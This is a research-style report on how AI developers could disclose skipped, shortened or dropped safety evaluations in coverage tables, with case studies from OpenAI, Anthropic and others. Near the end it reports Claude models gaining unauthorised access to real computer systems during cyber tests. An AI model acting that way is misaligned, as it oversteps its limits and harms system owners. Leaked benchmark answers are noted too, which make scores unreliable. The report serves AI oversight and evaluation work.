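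ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. A company that wants certification must produce a Statement of Applicability, which covers security controls such as rules for passwords and backups. The 2022 edition, as quoted in the consultancy High Table's guide *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability*, requires the company to list the controls it needs, justify including them, state whether it has implemented them, and justify excluding any control in Annex A, the standard's reference list. The 2013 wording, quoted in SecAware's *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)* (2022), is almost identical.

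Annex A makes omissions visible because every company starts from the same list. The 2022 edition has 93 controls, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, so a company that covers only 90 must explain the other three. AI developers have no shared list of dangerous-capability evaluations, so each developer has to build its own. Even a shared list would have limits. SecAware points out that the standard's notes contradict themselves by describing Annex A as both comprehensive and not exhaustive.

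A public example is the software company Visma Verzuim's *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023), which lists for each control whether it applies, the justification and the current status. The document has a version number and a review date, and opens with a declaration by management that the measures have been confirmed. A coverage table could likewise open with a statement from whoever approved the release that the list is complete.

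The duty to justify inclusions would also help readers of AI reports spot easy tests that a developer added to raise its share of completed evaluations. Neither GRI's four explanations nor the ISO clause covers how a gap affects an overall conclusion, so a developer that borrows these formats still has to add the last column of the coverage table.

### A reason backed by an audit: SWE-bench Verified

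In February 2026, OpenAI gave unusually detailed evidence for retiring SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The benchmark doesn't measure a dangerous capability directly, but it still mattered for safety. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described autonomous software engineering as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

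Each of the benchmark's 500 problems comes from a real fault in open-source software. The model writes a fix, and hidden software tests check whether it works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown.

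OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team rechecked every fault they found. Of the 138 problems, 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

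The 59.4% is the share of broken problems among those that models often failed, not across the whole benchmark. The broken problems number about 82, or 16% of the full set, so a model that had never seen the answers could hardly score above 84%, and the best score was already close to that.

Many models had some of the answers in their training data, though. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or precise details of the problem text for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

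OpenAI gives most of an adequate reason: the faults, the method for finding them, worked examples that any programmer can check, and a date. It was auditing a benchmark that it had built and on which it competed, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI does not explain how the two problems affect its safety conclusions. Faulty tests reject correct work and make a model look weaker, while leaked answers make it look stronger. A developer worried about autonomy should worry more about faulty tests. OpenAI could have added a sentence on whether any earlier judgement about autonomy had depended on these scores.

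OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, saying it was imperfect but less affected by leaked answers. Months later it audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated those tasks and judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review, with five engineers per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation. A developer that had entered "replaced by SWE-Bench Pro" in a coverage table in March would have had to revise the entry by its next report. Anyone who gives replacement as a reason should state what checks the new test has had and who did them.

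### When naming the gap could help an attacker

Detailed reasons can be dangerous. If a row reads "Dropped: help with evading one named DNA-screening system", an attacker learns about a route to a weapon and that the developer hasn't checked whether its model can help with it.

Publishing details can create an information hazard, meaning that the facts themselves help somebody do damage. It can also create an attention hazard by drawing people to a possibility they hadn't considered, even if the facts are easy to find.

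Most rows carry little risk of either kind. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that Larch's developer didn't finish its persuasion study. Anyone can also test a released model for a broad danger such as phishing, whether or not the developer reports skipping that test. The risk is greatest when a row names a particular target, method or pathogen that isn't widely discussed, especially if the safeguards for it are also untested.

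The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* gives guidance on what to publish. The forum is an industry body, and the guidance reflects early thinking among its member companies after discussions with experts. It covers only biology, but its three tiers transfer fairly easily to other domains. This report adds the right-hand column below.

| Tier | Who sees the information | What it includes | Matching parts of a coverage table |
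|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | Scientific domain, general method, models tested, main findings, limitations of the study | Risk domain, size, status, model tested, effect on the conclusion |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed analysis of results, ways of enhancing the model | The exact danger tested and the full reason for a gap |
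| 3. Private | The developer and, where appropriate, evaluators or national security agencies | Specific weaknesses of the model, training data, private test sets | Anything that shows how to exploit the gap |

The forum doesn't discuss tests that never took place. The closest item is "Limitations of the study", which the forum puts in the public tier. That supports at least publishing the fact that a gap exists.

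Experts disagreed about the second tier. Many wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing, but the forum found too little consensus for that. The forum instead suggests publishing the number of hours spent, or general principles such as the use of tools. A developer could describe a shortened test similarly, as "80 hours of expert prompting planned, 30 completed", without revealing any prompts.

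Under the forum's guidance, the right tier for many items depends on the result. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. Some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less dangerous if the claim is true. A developer that skips a test because the capability is "out of reach" is making such a claim and should publish its evidence in full.

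If a developer shortens rows only when the results are bad, readers, including attackers, will learn to treat every short row as a sign of bad results. It is safer to decide in the dated plan which rows to shorten, based on the subject of each test. If a test turns up something unexpected, the developer can still shorten other rows later, with a note that it made the change after seeing results.

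### Letting an independent party vouch for the details

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, has a rule for sensitive information that could apply to these rows. A public report loses no points for leaving out details if it states that the developer gave those particular details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute. The independent party must also provide an attestation about them.

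The rule is looser for methods of defeating safeguards, where a footnote accepts sharing the details with at least one third party and doesn't mention an attestation. The stricter version is better for a coverage table because an institute that has received a file may not have read it. STREAM's reporting template has no field for attestations, so the developer and the institute have to agree on the wording. A useful attestation would confirm that the institute has read the full row, that the public row agrees with it, that the missing details are dangerous rather than just embarrassing, and that the developer has fairly described the effect on its safety conclusion.

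The institute's statement is less credible if the developer can choose who attests, or can withdraw the institute's access after it asks an awkward question. Readers should at least know the institute's name and the date of its statement.

### Shortening a row without hiding it

McCaslin and colleagues use a fictional test question about modifying a pathogen to show how to cut text visibly. They black out the pathogen and the method, and mark each cut in the sample answer with a note of what is missing, such as four protocol steps of about 600 words. They also state that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. This lets readers judge how demanding the test is without learning anything about making a weapon.

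A coverage table can follow the same principle. In the invented example below, a developer planned to test whether its model could take control of one make of water pump.

| Column | Full row, given to a government institute | Public row |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Cyber | Cyber |
| Evaluation | Taking control of water pumps from one named manufacturer | Cyber test 4: attacks on industrial equipment |
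| Planned version and size | Version 1, 30 tasks on the manufacturer's simulator | Version 1, 30 tasks |
| Status | Dropped | Dropped |
| Model tested | None | None |
| Reason for any gap | The manufacturer found an unfixed flaw in its pumps and withdrew the simulator on 4 May; the head of safety testing cancelled the test on 6 May | No access to test equipment; the head of safety testing cancelled the test on 6 May |
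| Effect on the safety conclusion | No evidence on these pumps; the model failed all tasks on two other makes | No evidence on one type of equipment; the institute attested to this row on 20 May |

The public row omits the manufacturer and the flaw, either of which could help an attacker. Readers can still count the gap, see what kind of reason the developer gave, and ask the institute about it.

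If even "industrial equipment" reveals too much, the developer can write just "Cyber test 4". If the risk domain is itself sensitive, the developer can combine several rows into one, such as "three further evaluations: two run, one dropped". McCaslin and colleagues' fictional developer does something similar with its 12 undisclosed threat scenarios. That number would be more useful beside the number planned, because readers could then tell 12 out of 12 from 12 out of 20.

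The developer should never remove a row from the totals. GRI similarly accepts no reason for omitting seven basic disclosures, including the list of topics on which a company has its most significant effects. A coverage table should always give the number of planned evaluations and the status of each, since neither shows an attacker how to do anything.

Developers can also withhold details temporarily. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share a model's specific weaknesses more widely once they have fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. The developer in the example could add a line to the public row promising to publish the full row once the manufacturer repairs its pumps, or by the following May at the latest.

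## What current model reports say about skipped and shortened tests

Developers were publishing model reports before any of these standards existed, and their accounts of missing tests vary widely. Some developers say which tests they skipped and why. Others don't mention the gaps, so readers can find them only by comparing the report with an older one, a competitor's, or a promise the company made.

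### Grades for three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti graded three model reports against version 1 of STREAM, which they had helped write. The reports were OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (version of 27 June 2025). These were among the most detailed reports of the time. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little about chemical and biological tests to grade.

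For most tests, two of the three graders separately graded every criterion and noted the passages they based each grade on. All three then met to settle their disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and sent the grades to the companies' safety teams for comment. The Gemini report had only one initial grader because time ran short, as the paper discloses in a footnote.

Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, so the graders counted 23. They gave each criterion the best grade that any test in any report had earned on it. Sixteen criteria were at least partly met, eight of them fully. No report met the other seven.

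Judging each of the three reports by its best-documented test makes the report look better than it was. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, its test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

The seven unmet criteria include a sample question, a full description of elicitation, and, most important for a coverage table, the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic had published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI had used "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither had explained how several results would combine into a higher risk rating. Readers therefore can't work out how a missing test affects the conclusion.

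Reed and colleagues list the number of questions among the details that developers could add by looking up the benchmark's original paper. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a developer shortened the test. A spreadsheet accompanying Reed and colleagues' paper gives the grade and reasoning for every criterion.

One of their examples is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find the fault in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio recommended a harder version, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI hadn't skipped anything, since SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report. But a developer that wanted to reuse o1's results for o3 could have wrongly cited the equal scores as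 evidence that the models were equally capable.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other published work, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is rough, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Still, it is much more worrying than a chart showing modest progress over the previous Gemini.

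The grades reflect reports as of spring 2025. Reed and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise on newer models, and they have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

### Eight companies side by side

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has compared how eight companies tested for dangerous capabilities, using one 2025 model from each. The comparison works as a rough coverage table made by outsiders. Each entry covers one company and one of four risk domains, and either summarises the tests the company disclosed or reads "Not Mentioned". The version below shortens the entries.

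| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Automated AI research | Scheming and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tests described | Tests described | Tests described | Tests described |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tests described | Tests described | Tests described | Tests described |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tests described | Tests described | Tests described | Tests described |
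| Meta, Llama 4 | Tests mentioned, no details | General description | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Tests described | Tests described | Not mentioned | Tests described |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Only the model version | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

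Fourteen of the 32 entries are "Not mentioned". The same four headings apply to every company, so the gaps are easy to see. Meta and xAI disclosed nothing about automated AI research, although three of their competitors tested for it.

Some of the original entries contain details that would fit a coverage table. The institute notes that Google left out two RE-Bench tasks for security reasons, and that Anthropic tested for biological risks but not chemical ones. It says that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai ran their final tests on the version they released, but doesn't say that the other four companies did. It also lists 477 problems for OpenAI's run of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500, without explaining the difference.

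The institute worked from published documents and had no plans to compare them with, so "not mentioned" doesn't show whether DeepSeek never planned a cyber test of R1, dropped one or withheld the result. Meta's entry for biology and chemistry is clearer because Meta stated that it had run evaluations designed by experts, though it gave neither the method nor the scope. A coverage table would have a row for these marked "run", with the details withheld.

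When a report groups its tests by domain, readers can easily spot a missing domain, but they can tell that a test is missing within a domain only if the company admits it, as Google did.

Bowen and colleagues analysed companies' safety disclosures in early 2025 and found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards, and often reported results too vaguely to be useful to policymakers.

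### The fine-tuned models that OpenAI promised to test

Fine-tuning is extra training that makes a model better at a particular kind of task. In safety testing, developers can use it to find out how good a model could become at something dangerous, such as designing a biological weapon, if somebody trained it for that purpose. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that developers who skip this step underestimate the risk. According to Adler, only OpenAI had committed to this step, and its public reports didn't make clear whether it was following through.

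The Financial Times looked into the same commitment and found that OpenAI had tested fine-tuned versions only of older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve one biological task, but gave no such result for any newer model. In a coverage table, the row for o3-mini would be "run on an earlier model" if OpenAI had used the GPT-4o result to judge o3-mini, and "dropped" if it hadn't.

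OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply doesn't address Adler's complaint, which was about OpenAI's own promise, though it is a reasonable answer to a charge of falling below industry norms.

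The Financial Times also quoted a former technical employee who called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of finished models. OpenAI answered that its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final versions. The company could support this claim with the kind of comparison specified in STREAM's criterion 3(i).

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported Adler's objection that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, although he was happy overall to see the framework updated. OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models.

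The change to persuasion testing was the more visible of the two. OpenAI announced what would replace the tests, and people could argue about it. A researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously thought the decision was sensible, partly because persuasion is hard to measure before release. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research centres, objected that persuasion can be deadly for children and for people who know little about AI. The end of the fine-tuning requirement became more widely known because a former employee had read the old version closely.

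A developer that revises its framework and then lists its planned evaluations only from the new version could mark every row of its coverage table "run" without mentioning the tests it used to require. It should therefore also check the previous framework and the previous model report, and keep a row for anything that has been removed. OpenAI's first table after the change would have had a row for persuasion marked "dropped", with the new policy as the reason, and another row for fine-tuned models.

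OpenAI did later run tests of this kind. METR (2025) reviewed the company's method for testing whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to reach the "High" capability level in OpenAI's framework. The tests covered biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity, two of the three categories that the framework tracks. They were especially relevant for this model because users can fine-tune a downloaded model without the developer's knowledge. OpenAI asked METR to recommend only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR recommended 17, but the time limit excluded any test that needed a month.

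Readers of Adler's post disagreed about how much tests of fine-tuned models can show. One pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on release day, because users go on to develop better software around it. Someone replied that this was true, but that companies sometimes have specialised versions in house and don't seem to test those either. The second point is more useful for a coverage table, because a version that already exists can have its own row.

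### Skipped tests in Anthropic's 2026 reports

Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 is more open about omitted tests. Anthropic wrote that it limited its chemical and biological testing to automated evaluations because the model "does not push the capability frontier". It ran no expert red-teaming sessions or uplift trials. This follows a general policy in the same report that Anthropic may skip its most laborious tests for models weaker than its best.

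The report also has a table of five automated biological evaluations that Anthropic conducted. The table has no status column, so every test in it is a finished one. To find what is missing, a reader can use an older report in place of the plan. The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 is convenient for this, though imperfect because Opus models are larger than Sonnet models. The coverage table below combines Sonnet 5's five tests with those that Anthropic listed under biological risk in February.

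| Evaluation | Status for Sonnet 5 | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology tasks | Run | None needed |
| Virology questions with images | Run | None needed |
| Evading DNA synthesis screening | Run | None needed |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Run | None needed |
| Predicting how virus shells package DNA | Run | None needed |
| BioMysteryBench, on computational biology | Run, but listed under general abilities | None needed |
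| Creative biology uplift trial | Dropped | Model not at the frontier |
| Virology protocol uplift trial | Dropped | Model not at the frontier |
| Red-teaming by experts | Dropped | Model not at the frontier |
| Creative biology, automated version | Dropped | None found beside the list of tests |
| Short computational biology tasks | Dropped | None found beside the list of tests |

Anthropic's reason applies to the three rows that need human participants, but not to the last two, which are automated and presumably easy to repeat. Anthropic may have retired those two because they were saturated, or explained their absence in the report on one of the models released between February and June. Someone who reads only the Sonnet 5 report wouldn't know they had existed.

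Anthropic had a fairly good reason to leave out the human uplift trials. It already treats Sonnet 5 as meeting its CB-1 threshold, meaning the model can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It has put the matching safeguards in place, so a trial that confirmed this ability would have changed nothing. The missing trials matter more for the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new kinds of weapon. Anthropic relies there on automated tests and on its finding that Sonnet 5 is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.8.

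Anthropic's explanation for chemical weapons is weaker. It says it did no dedicated red-teaming for them, then describes its monitoring and the filters that block the most dangerous content. These safeguards may well reduce the risk, but they don't measure what the model knows about chemistry, and they aren't a reason to skip testing it.

The cyber sections of the two reports have even less in common. In February, Anthropic's had headings for five kinds of hacking challenge, Cybench, and an assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June, it had four different tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym and Firefox 147. Of these, only CyberGym appears in the February report, under general abilities. The new set is probably better, since Opus 4.6 had already solved nearly all of Cybench. But readers can't follow any cyber test from one safety section to the next.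 Adding a row for each retired test, with its last score, would fix that.

Anthropic also dropped its short section on radiological and nuclear risks between its February and June reports. The February threshold covered all four CBRN dangers, but the June thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. As with OpenAI and persuasion, the change is in the framework, which determines the list of tests.

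In both reports, Anthropic tests several snapshots taken at different points in training and, for many dangerous-capability evaluations, reports the highest score. This complicates the column for the model tested, because the score may belong to a version that nobody outside the company uses. Reporting the highest score is cautious, unlike testing only an early checkpoint, and the row still counts as "run" if the release model was also given the full test. But the highest of several scores is partly luck. If four equally capable snapshots each had a true score of 40% on a 100-question test, luck could raise the highest score by up to about 5 points. Anthropic should name the snapshot and give the release model's score beside it.

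By autumn Anthropic was giving the same reason for other small models. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes each model, Anthropic (2026) explains that it gave Claude Haiku 5.5 only automated chemical and biological tests because the model "is not at the frontier". Anthropic estimated that Haiku was well below Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in its ability to help develop new biological weapons. Since none of those three models had reached CB-2, it concluded that Haiku hadn't either.

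The tested models here are stronger than the untested one, unlike an early checkpoint, so their results should set an upper limit on its abilities. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one thing. Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic disclosed this and added that the model struggled to design new sequences from its predictions. A developer that relies on a stronger model's result should check each test for exceptions like this one.

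The summaries also give the number of automated tests related to CB-1 without naming them. Anthropic cites four for Haiku 5.5 but three for Sonnet 5.5, which it had released shortly before. Without the names, somebody who reads only the summaries can't tell whether Anthropic dropped a test for Sonnet 5.5, added one for Haiku 5.5, or merely chose to mention a different number.

### Saturated tests and a survey of 16 employees

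Separately from the unfinished tests, Anthropic had to decide before releasing Opus 4.6 whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic had set scores on automated tests below which it could rule this out, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. On one test, the model more than doubled its usual performance when given experimental supporting software. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, and concluded that the model was below the threshold for full automation.

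METR examined this evidence, which Anthropic also used in its Risk Report of February 2026, a document about the combined risk from all its models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several faults in the survey:

- The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its software. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box.
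- The survey's title and introduction told employees that it would help to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. The table with the key question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could nudge people towards lower estimates.
- Five of the 16, or 31%, at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five, and only those five, to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

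METR saw only summaries of these follow-up conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. It doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, because its own experiments had shown that software developers are poor at estimating how AI affects their work. It considered the small number of participants a minor issue.

METR also objected to what Anthropic had chosen to measure. A model that carried out all the experiments while people still set the direction could speed up AI research enormously without completely replacing any researcher, so ruling out full automation does not rule out that danger. In the Sonnet 5 report four months later, Anthropic's description of the risk included models that "dramatically accelerate" research.

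METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had considered only Anthropic's published evidence.

A coverage table for this domain could have had "run" in every row, because Anthropic completed its automated tests and all 16 employees took part in the survey. The weakness would have appeared only in the last column, and only if Anthropic had written something like "scores roughly at the rule-out level; conclusion rests on staff opinion". Anthropic did publish both facts in its report on the model. Readers of a coverage table should check that column most carefully when every status is reassuring.

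### An internal model that missed part of the suite

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that had not been through the full set of pre-deployment tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2.

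The last fact explains the gap but only partly excuses it. Nobody outside the company can ask Model 2 for help with a weapon, so tests of misuse by the public can wait. That reasoning doesn't apply to tests of whether a model would deceive its overseers or speed up AI research, because a developer's own staff give a model its widest access and its most sensitive work. A coverage table attached to a model report wouldn't reveal the problem, because unreleased models have no model report. Anthropic could instead add a coverage table to its Risk Reports, with rows for every model in use inside the company.

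It is unclear how much the missing tests would have shown. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had become saturated, so they no longer registered improvements. With saturated tests, a developer could run every one on Model 2 and still be unable to distinguish it from Mythos 5.

The Risk Report also applies a revised threshold, a change that no status mark would show. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now a model has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. Because the same test scores can lead to a different conclusion when the threshold changes, the last column should state which version the developer applied.

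A coverage table lists planned tests, so it can't show a gap that nobody planned to test for. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons content didn't run on the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on its models. Anthropic later wrote that its February report "did not consider" these platforms as a source of risk. It reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Nobody had thought to check the filters there, so even an accurate coverage table from February would have had no row for that check.

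### Cyber evaluations halted after break-ins

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, made public on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during safety tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the evaluations, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5, again without safeguards, took a series of unauthorised actions online. This time the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in response.

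A developer can mark a halted test by the same rules as a run stopped by a software fault, but "halted after a security incident" would be too vague a reason, because the two sets of incidents had different causes. The outside company can correct a configuration mistake before it resumes testing. The British case involved no such mistake, so better isolation alone might not be enough, and the testers may have to reconsider how much access they give a model without safeguards.

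The incidents are also evidence about the models, so the last column should describe what the model did. It should also state that the model acted without its safeguards, since the version customers use might have refused.

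## How outsiders can check a coverage table

Most of the gaps in Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports became known because the developer admitted them or somebody compared two documents. A coverage table would make such comparisons quicker. But the developer writes the table, and could leave out a row or mark a half-finished test "run". Readers can catch some of these errors with public documents, and an assessor with access to the developer's records can catch more.

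### Using only public documents

A reader needs the coverage table, the developer's current safety framework and the version before it, the report on its previous model, and anything outside evaluators have published about the new model. This section again uses Larch, the invented model with 12 planned evaluations, as its example.

The reader lists each danger level in the framework and looks for a row in the table that tests it. Suppose Larch's framework has two levels for biology and chemistry, one for helping beginners make known weapons and one for helping experts design new ones. The table has four rows in that domain, more than in any other, but all four are about known weapons, so the developer planned no tests for the second level. The reader also checks the older framework, because it may include a danger that the developer has since stopped testing for, as OpenAI did with persuasion.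 If a danger is in neither version, this check can't show that tests for it are missing.

Next, the reader checks that the table has a row for each safety evaluation in the previous model's report. Developers rename tests, so the reader should match them by subject and number of questions as well as by name. Comparing Anthropic's February and June reports this way revealed two automated biology tests that were in the February report but missing from the June one, with no obvious explanation. The method works only for tests that the developer once published. If a developer planned a test for two models in a row and dropped it both times without saying so, the test would appear in neither report.

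Statements by outside evaluators are especially useful because the developer didn't write them. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI models, has a standard for such work called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies AEF-1. SecureBio names the evaluations it ran, their settings and results, the model versions it received, and when it had access. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge some capability, it says so in its public report.

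A reader can compare these details with the matching row. If the developer entered "release model" but SecureBio had an early snapshot, the row should read "run on an earlier model". SecureBio also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, so its report should show whether the developer supplied one.

SecureBio's list covers the evaluations it ran. Its published practices don't commit it to listing tests it proposed but never got to run, although its statement about limited access might mention them. Other evaluators may publish nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside assessments take place under confidential contracts, and that developers sometimes don't disclose who the evaluators were. If an evaluator hasn't reported a test, that is therefore only weak evidence that the test didn't take place.

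The reader then looks for domains with no full run on the release model. Larch has two, deception and persuasion. Repeating this count for each danger level is useful because a domain can have full runs but none for its most serious danger, as is the case with Larch's cyber domain.

### Striking out the weak rows

Finally, the reader can cross out the weak rows and see which safety conclusions still have support. A reassuring row is weak if the true result could plausibly be above the level of concern, or if the test produced no valid results. The reader can't judge this from the row's status alone. Larch's developer ran the paper-reproduction test only on the March checkpoint, but the score was so far below the level of concern that the row can stay. Alarming rows should always stay, even if the developer shortened the test.

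A row can also be weak because nobody outside the company can examine the evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, to list every safety claim in a paper, with its scope and the material needed to check it. A claim would get full weight if that material is public, and strong but qualified support if only a confidential panel or approved auditor can see it. If no outsider can see it, the authors could mention the result as context but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold.

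The rule is for research papers, but it also suits coverage tables. A reader would treat a withheld result as weak evidence unless an independent party had attested to it. This is hard on a developer that ran a good test and had sound reasons for secrecy, but the developer can still withhold the result if it claims less.

Larch's table comes out of this exercise as follows.

| Risk domain | Rows left | What they can still support |
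|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Knowledge of pathogens; refusal of weapons requests | A claim about biological knowledge and one about safeguards, but none about laboratory work or planning chemical syntheses |
| Cyber | Short challenges; flaws in published code | A claim about separate hacking skills, but none about attacking a whole network |
| Automated AI research | Both rows | A claim that the model is below the level of concern, if the engineering test was also reassuring |
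| Deception | The 310 valid scenarios | A claim about shorter scenarios |
| Persuasion | None | No claim |

If the developer had concluded that Larch was below every danger level, the results would fully support that conclusion in at most one domain in five. This check relies on the developer's scores and status marks being accurate, so it would not catch an evaluation falsely marked "run".

### What public evidence allowed for Claude Mythos 5.1

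In September 2026, outside reviewers used public evidence to examine Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 didn't reach CB-2, the company's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers agreed that the model probably didn't reach it but had several complaints about the evidence.

Anthropic's case rested mostly on red-teaming, in which the model had failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or reliable technical guidance. The reviewers thought that fewer than ten experts might have taken part, and only three had given feedback on chemical weapons. A coverage table could mark all of this red-teaming as "run" and show the small number of experts only in the size column. Without the red-teaming results, the conclusion would depend on automated tests, and the reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May.

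One of the automated tests, on modelling and designing RNA sequences, may have understated the model's ability. People could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that people had received two to ten times the model's resources. The estimate is loose, since those prices alone give a ratio of 6 to 15 ($300 to $750 against $50).

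Cost is also an indirect way to judge whether the model had a large enough token budget. The reviewers suggested a more direct check, that Anthropic publish scores at larger budgets. If the score keeps rising beyond one million tokens, the original result understated the model's ability.

The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. For some other risks, including autonomy, it had given third parties a checkpoint similar to the final model. If Anthropic never planned an outside test for chemical and biological risks, a coverage table would have no row for one, and readers would have to spot the gap by noticing that Anthropic was the only evaluator listed for those risks. Public documents can't rule out a private assessment that Anthropic didn't mention. The reviewers wanted a third party to see all the non-public data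 behind the decision and to get answers to follow-up questions.

### Checking the developer's records

An assessor with that kind of access should first get the dated plan, preferably from the institute or repository that held it. If the only copy comes from the developer, the assessor should check it against the published hash.

The assessor then compares the plan with the run logs, looking for a log for every row to find tests that the developer marked "run" but never ran. The assessor also checks that every log has a row, to find tests that the developer ran but left out. An unwelcome result would probably be among these omitted tests.

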